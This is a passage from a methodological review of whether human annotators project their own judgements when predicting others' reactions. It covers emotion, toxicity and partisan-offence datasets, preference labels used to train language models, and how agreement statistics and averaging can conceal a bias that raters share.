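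Projection could explain the in-group's advantage, because annotators who ask themselves how they would have felt should guess better when they resemble the author. But people of the author's age and background may also know more about how the author's peers write, for example whether a smiley face is sincere. The result would be the same under either explanation. The annotators' own reactions might have distinguished the two, but Li and colleagues don't report collecting them.

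It isn't obvious which reaction an annotator should record when labelling a post on its author's behalf. One author wrote a post introducing a pet dove and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. An annotator who is afraid of birds might feel uneasy reading it, but she might also think she would feel love if she had a new pet. If she answers "fear", she has projected her reaction as a reader, whereas if she answers "love", she has imagined herself as the author and her answer is right. Researchers studying projection would have to ask annotators for both reactions.

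Some of the errors probably had causes other than projection. Many of the misjudged posts came from Reddit discussions, and annotators saw them without the rest of the conversation. Others seemed full of feeling, but their authors had labelled them "neutral". The language models' better recall also suggests that the posts contained clues most of the human annotators missed.

### Predicting what men and women find toxic

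When the target is a group, annotators can estimate what share of it holds a view. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, used 120 online comments, half hostile to women and half to men. They first asked 274 women and 272 men to rate comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". About 55 women and 54 men rated each comment, and the share of each gender who rated it toxic or very toxic became the target judgement.

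Another 258 people then predicted those shares. Some estimated the percentage of women who would find each comment toxic, some the percentage of men, and some both. Each version included male and female annotators, so Duan and colleagues had predictions from people inside and outside each target group.

The predictions were often less accurate than the same number of answers from members of the target group about their own views. The predictions varied less from person to person, but their average was further from the truth. They were worthwhile when members of the target group were expensive to recruit and the budget was small. People who estimated both percentages gave better estimates than people who estimated only one.

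When people predict the views of their own gender, projection alone cannot explain an error in their average prediction. If 70 per cent of women find a comment toxic and every woman assumes that all women share her view, 70 per cent of female annotators will answer "100 per cent" and the rest will answer "0 per cent". The average is 70 per cent, which is correct even though every individual answer is wrong. For the average to be wrong, the annotators must have something else in common, such as a belief that women are harder to offend than they are. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that the annotators in this dataset tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic, and that predicting the other gender's views increased errors most when women predicted men's.

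Projection can shift the average prediction when women predict how men will label a comment. If 70 per cent of women but only 50 per cent of men find a comment toxic, women who assume that men share their view will predict, on average, that 70 per cent of men find it toxic, which is 20 points too high. Projection would therefore produce an underestimate only on comments that women find less toxic than men do.

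Duan and colleagues did not let people who had rated the comments take part in the prediction task, and their procedure does not ask the predictors for their own ratings. This avoids a problem: people asked for both a prediction and a rating in one session may try to look consistent. But it also means that nobody can compare an annotator's prediction with her own judgement.

A researcher could use gender as a rough substitute. If annotators project, women's and men's predictions about the same target should differ in the same direction as their groups' own ratings:

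women's average prediction − men's average prediction = w × (share of women who find it toxic − share of men who do)

In the example, a projection weight w of 0.5 would make women's predictions ten points higher than men's, whether both groups are predicting women or men. Duan and colleagues have released their data, so someone could look for this pattern across the 120 comments.

It would be a weak test. With about 55 raters of each gender, the measured difference between women and men on a single comment has a margin of error of up to 19 points, which could easily exceed the real difference. Women and men may also have different stereotypes of men, so their predictions could differ even if their own judgements had no influence.

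### Predicting offence across party lines

Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues recorded all three judgements in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 were about politics in general, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 the word "gun". They chose the general comments so that a third were easy for automatic classifiers to label offensive, a third were easy to label inoffensive, and a third got conflicting labels from the classifiers.

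Twenty American annotators, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, labelled each comment. Each annotator said whether they found the comment offensive, then whether members of each of the other two groups would. Weerasooriya and colleagues call the second judgement "vicarious offense". Each group's own judgements are what the other two groups were trying to predict.

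To measure accuracy, they took each group's majority label and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the comments, a kappa of 0.46 means agreement on 73 per cent of them.

The third column of the table shows how well each group predicted the others on the general comments. The last column shows how well the predictors' own labels matched the target group's own labels. That is the score the predictors would have received if they had all repeated their own labels instead of predicting.

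| Who predicted | Target group | Kappa of predictions | Kappa of predictors' own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups. They predicted Democrats less well than Independents did, and Independents less well than Democrats did. Republicans were also the hardest group to predict.

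The comparison with the last column suggests that predictions helped very little. Each of the six scores is within 0.04 of what the group would have got by repeating its own labels. With 1,110 comments, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

In one of the paper's examples, the annotators seem to have just repeated their own labels. Republicans expected Independents to be as offended as they were by a comment that Donald Trump and others involved in the Capitol insurrection should be in prison, but Independents were not offended.

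When people predict another group's labels, they can depart from their own labels often without becoming more accurate. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ on 300 of 1,000 comments, and Democrats predicting Republicans' labels depart from their own on 200. If the groups differ on 100 of those 200 comments and agree on the other 100, the departures make 100 predictions right and 100 wrong. The Democrats still get 700 right, the same as if they had given their own label every time.

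### Shared projection or a shared stereotype

On the general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed more about what Republicans find offensive (a kappa of 0.49) than any two groups agreed about anything else. But their predictions agreed less with Republicans' own labels (0.37 and 0.35), so the two groups had often made the same mistakes.

Projection would produce this pattern because Democrats and Independents have similar tastes. Their own labels agreed at 0.43, the highest agreement between any two groups. If both groups had assumed that Republicans shared their reactions, their predictions would also have agreed at 0.43, and would have been wrong wherever Republicans felt differently.

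A shared stereotype would also produce this pattern. Suppose Democrats and Independents both believe that Republicans don't mind swearing. Republicans labelled 94 per cent of the general comments containing one common swear word as offensive, and Democrats 88 per cent. Anyone who relied on the stereotype would have been wrong about many of the same comments, even if they found the swearing offensive themselves.

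The exact figures slightly favour a shared belief as at least part of the explanation. If everyone had projected completely, two groups' predictions about a third would have agreed exactly as much as their own labels did. In fact they agreed a little more in all three cases:

| Groups that predicted | Target group | Kappa between their predictions | Kappa between their own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
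| Democrats and Independents | Republicans | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Independents and Republicans | Democrats | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Republicans and Democrats | Independents | 0.37 | 0.34 |

These differences are small and could have an innocent explanation. If a group's members vary less in their predictions than in their own judgements, the majority label depends less on which annotators were assigned to the comment, so two groups' majority labels can agree more often.

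For comments about abortion, Independents' and Republicans' own labels agreed at 0.36, but their predictions about Democrats agreed at 0.57. Those predictions had almost no relation to what Democrats found offensive, with kappas of 0.00 for Independents and −0.05 for Republicans. If both groups had only projected their own reactions, their predictions would have agreed no more than their own labels did. They probably had similar, mistaken ideas about what Democrats find offensive in these comments.

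On the same comments, Independents and Republicans would have predicted each other's labels more accurately if they had projected more. Independents' predictions of Republicans scored 0.15 and Republicans' predictions of Independents scored 0.18, but both would have scored 0.36 if they had repeated their own labels. Many of the people in Hoch's experiment also lost accuracy by moving away from their own judgement.

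The figures for abortion and guns need some caution, though. On comments about guns, no two groups agreed more than chance would predict, even about what they found offensive themselves. Weerasooriya and colleagues take this as evidence of deep disagreement, but kappa can also be close to zero when nearly all the comments receive the same label, because the agreement expected by chance is then already high.

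All of these figures compare majorities, but projection happens within individuals. Suppose eight Democrats label a comment. Six find it offensive, and six predict that Republicans will. The two majorities match, but this suggests projection only if the two Democrats who predict "not offensive" are the two who were not offended, rather than two of the six who were.

### A second analysis of the same annotators

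Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the whole collection, which they count as 2,338 comments. They measured how much annotators agreed with members of their own group and of other groups. One of their measures compares the groups' majority labels and, like kappa, corrects for chance.

This time, Democrats were the worst predictors. They scored 0.25 when predicting Republicans' answers, while Independents scored 0.35. When predicting Independents' answers, Democrats scored 0.27 and Republicans scored 0.32. On the general comments alone, Democrats had done better than the other group in both comparisons.

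The comments about abortion probably account for much of the reversal. Democrats predicted both other groups' views on these comments no better than chance, while Republicans and Independents predicted each other's with some success. Republicans and Independents also had more similar views on these comments, so each could predict the other fairly well by projecting their own. A group's rank as a predictor therefore depends on the subject and on how similar the target group is, so the rank is a poor measure of how well the group's members understand other people.

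This also affects Pandita and colleagues' suggestion that a project with a limited budget could use Independents to approximate the views of Democrats and Republicans. They base this on the finding that Independents predicted both parties relatively well, but Independents' own labels were also the closest to everyone else's. Independents may have no special insight into the two parties, only opinions that lie between them. If so, they would be a good choice for predicting Democrats and Republicans but not a group whose views are far from their own. Pandita and colleagues make the related point that most annotators may miss coded insults aimed at a marginal group.

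Pandita and colleagues' figures on agreement within each group also hint at how people made their predictions. If everyone had projected completely, members of a group would have agreed with each other exactly as much when predicting the other group's judgements as when giving their own. Among Republicans, the average share who sided with their group's majority was 82.4 per cent for their own judgements and 85.5 per cent for their predictions of Democrats' judgements. Among Democrats, it was 81.5 per cent for their own judgements and 79.7 per cent for their predictions of Republicans'.

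Republicans may have adjusted their answers toward a common picture of Democrats, while Democrats had more varied pictures of Republicans, but differences of two or three points are weak evidence for this. Pandita and colleagues warn that their significance tests are only a rough guide, because they ran so many that some would have given positive results by chance.

### What the individual answers could settle

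The dataset records each annotator's answers individually, so a researcher could test for projection directly. The simplest way is to compare Democrats who found a comment offensive with Democrats who didn't. If Democrats base their predictions on a shared stereotype, both groups should be equally likely to say that Republicans would be offended. If Democrats project, those who were offended should say so more often.

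Six or seven Democrats per comment are too few for a reliable comparison, but the researcher can pool the comments. At least six Democrats for each of 2,310 comments gives nearly 14,000 pairs, each containing a Democrat's own judgement and their prediction of Republicans' judgement. By Pandita and colleagues' figures, about 18 per cent of Democrats' own judgements went against their group's majority, so roughly 2,500 of the pairs would include a dissenting judgement.

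Pandita and colleagues also tried removing annotators with low scores on CrowdTruth, a method that rates annotators partly by how much they agree with others. Dropping 25 annotators raised nearly all of their measures of agreement. Some of the 25 were probably careless, but others may have had unusual tastes. A researcher testing for projection would have to keep annotators with unusual tastes, to check whether their predictions are unusual too.

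Differences between annotators, like shared stereotypes, can look like projection. Democrats who follow politics closely may take offence more easily and also see Republicans differently from how other Democrats do. Their predictions would then correlate with their own judgements even if neither influenced the other. The regression test described earlier partly addresses this by giving each annotator her own baseline. Because the comments came in batches of 30, the researcher can check whether an annotator is more likely to predict offence on the comments that offend her more than they offend other Democrats.

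The researcher should also separate comments that attack a party from comments that are merely crude. A Democrat who finds swearing offensive may assume that Republicans do too. But if she enjoys a joke about Trump, she may be more certain that Republicans will hate it. Her prediction would then move in the opposite direction from her own judgement, and w would be negative. If w were 0.3 for crude comments and −0.3 for partisan ones, and the two kinds were equally common, the average would be zero and the researcher might wrongly conclude that nobody had projected.

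Careless answers are harder to deal with. Annotators took a median of about 23 minutes per batch, or 46 seconds per comment, and had to answer several questions about each comment. Someone in a hurry could give the same answer for herself, for Republicans and for Independents every time, which would look exactly like complete projection. Removing everyone who did this would also remove any annotators who sincerely believe that other people react as they do. It would be better to exclude people who fail separate attention checks, and to report the results with and without the annotators who always gave identical answers.

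Because each annotator predicted the labels of two groups, the data could also test Daniel Ames's proposal that people project more onto those who seem similar to themselves. Democrats' own labels were closer to those of Independents than to those of Republicans. If Democrats also saw Independents as more similar to themselves, their own judgement should have influenced their predictions about Independents more than those about Republicans. Annotators who rushed and repeated their own labels would do so equally for both groups, so a clear difference would be hard to explain by rushing.

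## Whether preference labels for language models contain projection

A preference label can contain projection only if the rater was judging on someone else's behalf. The annotators in the study of offence across party lines knew whose reactions they were predicting, but people who compare chatbot responses often don't know whose judgement they are meant to give.

No study of comparisons between language model responses appears to have recorded raters' own judgements, their predictions and the target judgements together. None even appears to compare human raters' predictions with users' own choices between the same two responses. The evidence is therefore indirect, starting with the instructions that raters receive.

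### What developers ask raters to do

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.) could have projected their own judgements whenever they had to infer what a user wanted, but inferring this was only part of their task.

Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, also from 2022, involves a vaguer question. To study how people read responses, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people relabel 1,000 of the helpfulness items, with instructions adapted from Anthropic's. Participants read a conversation and chose the more helpful of two replies, but the on-screen wording left open who the reply should help. They then picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Participants could have picked "more helpful" because they liked the reply themselves or because they thought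 the person asking would like it.

The text stayed blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers track their reading. Participants reread the response they chose in 38 per cent of trials and the prompt in 26 per cent. They may have reread the prompt less often because it was short, averaging 84 words, and they remembered it. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that they gave little thought to the person asking, whom they could learn about from the prompt.

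Participants in PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, gave their own preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe how 1,396 participants said which qualities mattered to them in a response, then rated responses from 21 language models. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also gave their own preferences, but on questions from their own ChatGPT histories, choosing the response they would prefer to receive.

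*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a much larger project, in which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions said which of two responses was better and by how much. The researchers encouraged them to check facts online, collected three to five labels per item, and kept the three that agreed most. These steps make sense if each item has a right answer, so the raters were probably meant to apply a shared standard.

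Other researchers explicitly ask raters to judge on someone else's behalf. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators chose the response they thought a famous person would prefer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students choose the coding answer that would better serve a described user, such as a beginner.

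| Data | What raters judge | Can the labels contain projection? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | The user's intent, the researchers' rules and their own view | Yes, where raters guess the user's intent |
| Anthropic's helpfulness items, as relabelled by de Langis and colleagues | Which reply is more helpful | Only if raters take this to mean helpful to someone else |
| PRISM | How good a response is for themselves | No |
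| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer they would prefer to receive | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Which response is better | Only if raters guess at what others want |
| *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* | Which response a famous person would prefer | Yes |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Which answer better serves a described user | Yes |

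A developer who trained a chatbot for schoolchildren on PRISM would still be giving it adults' tastes, even though none of the adults projected.

Authority, one of Coyne's three roles, does not appear in the table because none of these projects gave raters the right to decide how a chatbot should behave.

### Judging for a described person

Itzhak and colleagues mainly tested whether language models can judge coding answers from a particular user's point of view, and they used the six students to check the models' verdicts. Each student compared 12 pairs of answers on behalf of either a beginner or an advanced developer, and picked a winner or a tie on seven qualities such as clarity. On problems with their original wording, the students agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time and with the models 89 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower on eight comparisons whose problems the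 researchers had rewritten to suit the persona, and they call those results inconclusive.

The comparisons were easy, because the researchers had chosen shorter answers and pairs on which at least two of the language models agreed. They also wrote the personas themselves, so the students' choices could not be checked against a real beginner's. The students may have known what beginners need, shared a stereotype of beginners, or picked whichever answer they themselves found clearer.

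To help separate these possibilities, each student could judge the same pair for the beginner, for the expert and for herself. If two students disagree about a pair and each expects the beginner to share her own preference, they are probably projecting.

The choice of persona can greatly change the language models' verdicts. On one set of coding problems, they preferred GPT-5.1's answer to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's in 3 per cent of comparisons for the beginner and 91 per cent for the advanced developer. Part of this difference comes from the researchers' scoring, which weighted each quality differently for each persona. Still, someone who used her own taste for both personas would get many of these comparisons wrong.

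The annotators who judged for famous people had more explicit guidance. The researchers told them to assume that people like responses that support their views, and that a vegan would reject a dinner suggestion containing meat. Annotators who follow such rules rely on a theory about other people, so their own taste should matter less. But the researchers compared the labels with GPT-4's, which matched 78 per cent of the time on average, and not with the famous people's own choices. They also report that many annotators felt lost when comparing long responses, and a confused annotator may fall back on her own reaction.

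### Outside raters compared with real users

The closest existing study concerns whole conversations. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 people to chat with a language model about either an emotional experience or a topic such as the piano. The users rated how much they liked each conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outside raters read the text and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

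The outside raters' average rating correlated with the user's own rating at 0.35 for conversations about a topic, but at only 0.14 for emotional conversations, which could be due to chance. One user, who had told the chatbot about an exciting move out west, gave the conversation a 1, the lowest possible rating, while the outside raters gave it 3.67 on average.

Some of this gap is noise. The outside raters agreed poorly with one another, scoring below 0.25 on every question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even at a score of 0.25, the average of three raters could correlate with the user's judgement at no more than about 0.71, however well they understood the user, and lower agreement would reduce that limit.

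Projection could explain why the raters disagreed with both the users and one another. If three people with different tastes each imagine having the conversation themselves, they will report three different reactions. The raters were told to answer as if they were the user, which is close to asking them to do this. But raters who notice different parts of a 20-message conversation will also disagree, as Numaya and colleagues point out. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate record of how much each rater liked the conversation herself.

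Outside raters seem to agree with users more when a question leaves less room for taste. In *Substance over Style* (2025), which evaluates chatbots that coach people, experts and users agreed most on fairly objective questions about goal setting and less on subjective questions about preferences.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested predictions about individuals, though these concerned survey answers rather than chatbot responses. Annotators read a profile of a real survey respondent and predicted which of two answers that person had given. Three annotators judged each of 300 cases, and their majority verdict was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Any two annotators agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

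These figures are so low that annotators could have reached them without using the profiles. Suppose a question divides the public 72 to 28, the annotators are typical of the public, and each of them simply gives their own answer. Their majority verdict would then be right 64 per cent of the time, and any two annotators would agree 60 per cent of the time. Annotators who tried to use the profiles but often misread them could produce the same figures, so the figures don't prove that the annotators projected. Dong and colleagues don't report the annotators' own answers, which would show which of the two happened.

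Annotators who see little value in personalised responses aren't necessarily projecting. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared generic responses with ones tailored to a particular user, and saw only a marginal benefit from the tailoring. Projection could explain this, since a suggestion that fits someone else's job or hobbies may seem pointless to an annotator who doesn't share them. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users judged responses tailored to themselves. When the model had ordinary instructions about using their personal information, they preferred the response that drew on it in 39 per cent of comparisons and the one without it in 42 per cent. The two projects used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose.

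Most studies lack the target judgement, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected it from its participants. With their consent, a researcher could show the same pairs of responses to other people and ask which response they prefer and which they think the participant preferred. So far only automatic judges have made such predictions. A language model that saw the participant's personal information picked the response the participant clearly preferred about 60 per cent of the time.

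### How stable raters' own judgements are

A rater can only project a judgement she holds, and some raters' judgements change within days. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They repeated their preference 74 per cent of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of those who did not repeat their choice may have switched to that answer rather than to the other response.

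Instability in raters' choices makes projection look weaker, as does any other error in measuring their own judgement. Suppose each rater has a steady preference for every pair but reports it correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Two reports will then agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), as in the retest. In the earlier example with a 40-point gap, 70 per cent of raters who preferred response A and 30 per cent of those who preferred B predicted that users would prefer A. If the researcher records the raters' own choices on a different day, with the same error rate, a fifth of each recorded group will belong in the other. The figures become 62 and 38 per cent, and the gap falls to 24 points, although the raters are projecting as strongly as before.

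Projection biases training data more when a rater's tastes are stable. A rater who always likes short answers, and projects that taste, will consistently push her labels toward short answers. If she likes short answers on some days and long ones on others, she may project just as much each day, but her errors will mostly cancel out over thousands of labels.

Inconsistent annotators can still lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Their finding that the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts is based on these ratings, not on choices between responses. They identified inconsistent annotators by comparing each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The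 same annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points about 17 per cent of the time.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the rest. If these annotators also projected their own judgements, averaging their predictions would not remove the error. But the scale may explain part of the 13-point difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

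In PRISM, where people rated responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical content twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20 per cent of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This person's ratings are hard to explain as the projection of a lasting taste.

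Wenbin Wu's experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* is closer to ordinary preference labelling. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the swap in 91 per cent of these trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

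People may still have had a preference in these 91 per cent of trials. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, and Wu tested whether they would notice the swap, not whether they would choose the same response again. Some people who reported no swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice. A preference can also influence someone's prediction while she holds it, even if she soon forgets it.

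Wu's method could be used to test for projection. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped choice later made decisions that fitted it. After a swap, a researcher could ask raters which response users would prefer. If they lean toward the response they did not originally choose, the preference they now believe they have is probably influencing their prediction. A swap could reverse the preference itself, unlike Orhun and Urminsky's request for reasons.

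The same participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63 per cent of the time. Labels for these responses evidently depend a lot on who gives them, or when.

Chen and colleagues found that asking raters about their general tastes is a poor substitute for collecting their choices, noisy as those are. When they tried to predict which responses people in PRISM would prefer, personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone prefers improved it by 1.11 points. Features that the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to ratings as the qualities it did mention. To measure projection, a researcher therefore needs each rater's own choice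 for every pair. The result may also mean that individual tastes add little to what most people like, in which case raters who project would mostly be projecting tastes that they share.

### The rater's state as a rival explanation

A rater's own judgement and her prediction of what users want may be correlated because something else affects both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may change what raters reward over time. They note that some workers may rotate between moderating harmful content and comparing chatbot responses. A rater who has spent the morning reading violent posts might prefer gentle, reassuring answers in the afternoon and also predict that users want reassurance.

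If distress affects an annotator's own preference and her prediction separately, she isn't projecting, even though the two match. But if distress changes her preference, which then changes her prediction, she is projecting a preference that the work has given her. The labels would look the same in both cases. Adding a separate baseline for each work session to the regression would not solve the problem, because a new liking for reassurance affects only the pairs in which one response is more reassuring.

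Orhun and Urminsky's method of asking for reasons would help here, because it can change a rater's own judgement without changing how distressed she is.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data of their own. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and that less comes from people who compare responses. Preference datasets usually don't record what raters did before a task or how long they had been working, so existing data would rarely allow a direct check.

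### Whether findings on offence and emotion carry over

The tasks are similar enough to make projection in preference labels plausible. In both, a rater knows her own reaction immediately but has to infer someone else's. People often do this badly, as Li and colleagues found with authors' emotions and Numaya and colleagues found with how much users liked a conversation. "Which reply is more helpful?" also gives raters less guidance than a question about whether Republicans would be offended, so they may rely more on their own reactions.

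However, these studies mostly show that predictions are inaccurate. The study of offence across party lines recorded all three judgements, but even its published figures can't separate projection from shared stereotypes. A developer therefore has good reason to expect raters to misjudge users, but weaker reason to think projection will be the cause.

A reader guessing what an author felt has to imagine the experience that led to the post, but a rater comparing two chatbot responses can read exactly what the user will read. Her own reaction should therefore be better evidence of the user's, and relying on it may make her labels more accurate.

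Stereotypes probably also matter less for chatbot preference labels than for labels of offensiveness. Democrats have firm ideas about what Republicans find offensive, but few people have such ideas about what users who ask about sleep want from a chatbot. Raters without a belief about the users could project more, because they have little to go on besides their own judgement.

Projection also does no damage when one response is clearly better, since raters and users will then prefer the same one. Dong and colleagues believe that many comparisons in PRISM are like this. They asked GPT-4 to predict individual participants' choices and rate its certainty. For the predictions it rated as most certain, it was right about 90 per cent of the time when given the participant's full profile, and 88 per cent when given only their religion.

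Projection can therefore distort labels mainly when the better response is a matter of taste. Judging by the retest, raters' own choices may also be least stable on these pairs. A rater may still have a lasting preference for short or warm answers that is too weak to reliably decide any single pair but strong enough to shift her labels over several hundred pairs.

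## Why agreement and averaging can hide a shared bias

Developers often judge labels by how much raters agree, and collect several labels for each item so that individual mistakes cancel out. Both methods protect against careless raters, but not against a preference that most raters share and users don't. Raters who all like short answers will agree, and their average label will favour short answers no matter how many raters the developer hires.

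### What kappa and alpha measure

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, comes from this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but chose each of the two answers as often as they actually did.

Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of responses. Each picks the left-hand response 50 times, and they agree on 90 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Most users prefer the left-hand response in 50 of the pairs, but each rater agrees with the majority of users on only 55 of the 100. Each rater's kappa with that majority is therefore (0.55 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, barely better than guessing.

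These figures are compatible because the raters make mostly the same mistakes:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both raters match the users | 50 |
| Both raters contradict the users | 40 |
| Only the first rater matches the users | 5 |
| Only the second rater matches the users | 5 |

The raters could also agree on 90 of the 100 pairs if each matched the users on 95, or on only five. Low agreement is more informative. If two raters agree on only 60 pairs, one of them must differ from the users on each of the other 40, so they can't both match the users on more than 80.

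Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and can count large differences on a rating scale more heavily than small ones. Two raters who disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, when chance would produce about 50 per cent, have an alpha of about 0.8. Social scientists commonly accept data with an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable, so these raters would pass.

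Whether a shared taste counts as agreement beyond chance depends on how the researcher records the labels. Suppose two raters each pick the shorter response in 90 per cent of pairs and otherwise choose independently. They will agree on 82 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the researcher records each choice as "shorter" or "longer", chance agreement is also 82 per cent and kappa is zero. But if the responses appear in random order and the researcher records "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.64. That looks like decent reliability, but it comes entirely from a shared preference for short responses.

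### Splitting agreement by group, rater and pair

A single agreement figure for the whole pool of annotators leaves out a lot, so researchers break it down in several ways. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) compares agreement within groups of annotators with agreement between groups. It finds disagreement among experts, among non-experts, and across groups.

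Noisy labels limit how well any two groups can agree, so the paper also uses a version that corrects for noise. It divides the agreement between groups by the square root of the product of the two within-group figures. For example, if raters agree among themselves at 0.8 and users at 0.45, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.45) = 0.6. Agreement of 0.12 between raters and users would then be only a fifth of the limit, a strong sign that the two groups want different things.

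Comparing groups of raters exposes a shared bias only if one group is made up of users. Two groups can agree closely and both be wrong, as Democrats and Independents often were about what offends Republicans.

Agreement figures also have no direction. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, add one to their analysis of 135,556 labels from 8,472 annotators. They compare annotators who have some attribute, such as a particular religion, with everyone else who labelled the same posts. They then count how often the group chose the more hateful label and how often the less hateful one:

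intensity = (more hateful − less hateful) ÷ (more hateful + less hateful)

A second measure, prevalence, is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ. If a group differs from the others in 20 of 100 comparisons, prevalence is 0.2. If it chooses the more hateful label in 10 of those 20, intensity is zero and the differences look like noise. If it does so in 18, intensity is 0.8 and the group clearly leans one way, although raw agreement is 80 per cent in both cases. A developer could use the same method to count how often one group of raters picks the shorter response when another picks the longer. Giorgi and colleagues deliberately treat neither group as correct, so their measures show that groups differ but not which group is closer to an outside target.

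Researchers can also measure how often each rater disagrees with the others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an annotator's disagreement score on a text as the share of that text's other annotators who gave a different rating, and averages this over all the texts the annotator rated. If 70 of 100 raters pick response A and 30 pick B, those who pick B will score about 0.7 and those who pick A about 0.3. If users prefer B, the raters who seem least reliable are right, and a developer who drops them makes the labels worse.

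A developer who keeps dissenting annotators' labels may still lose their views in training. Lowmanstone and colleagues used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings, and found that the algorithms did worse on annotators who disagreed more with others.

The most detailed breakdown separates what belongs to the rater, to the pair, and to the combination of the two:

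prediction = overall average + rater effect + pair effect + rater–pair effect + noise

Suppose two raters predict users' judgements of two pairs of responses on the scale from −10 to +10. One rater predicts −5 for the first pair and −1 for the second, and the other predicts −1 and −5. Each rater averages −3, and so does each pair, so only a rater–pair effect or noise can explain why the predictions differ. A researcher could tell the two apart by having the raters label the same pairs again. A rater–pair effect could come from projection, for instance if one rater dislikes the headings in a particular response. If the researcher also collects the raters' own judgements, they can estimate the projection weight w from such differences, using the regression described earlier.

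But the overall average would be −3 whether users were at −3 or at +4. A taste that all the raters share ends up in the overall average or the pair effects, mixed with what they correctly know about users, and only target judgements can separate the two.

### What averaging removes

Duan and colleagues point out that everyone can agree on a false claim about what a group thinks. They add that people who disagree can still produce an accurate average if their errors are independent and random, so a good estimate does not require agreement. A developer therefore needs to know which errors cancel out in the average.

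Suppose raters know what users think, but each lets her own judgement influence her prediction with weight w:

prediction = (1 − w) × target judgement + w × own judgement

A rater's own judgement is the pool's average plus her personal quirk, which is positive for some raters and negative for others. Averaging the predictions of the whole pool gives:

average prediction = target + w × (pool's average − target) + w × average quirk

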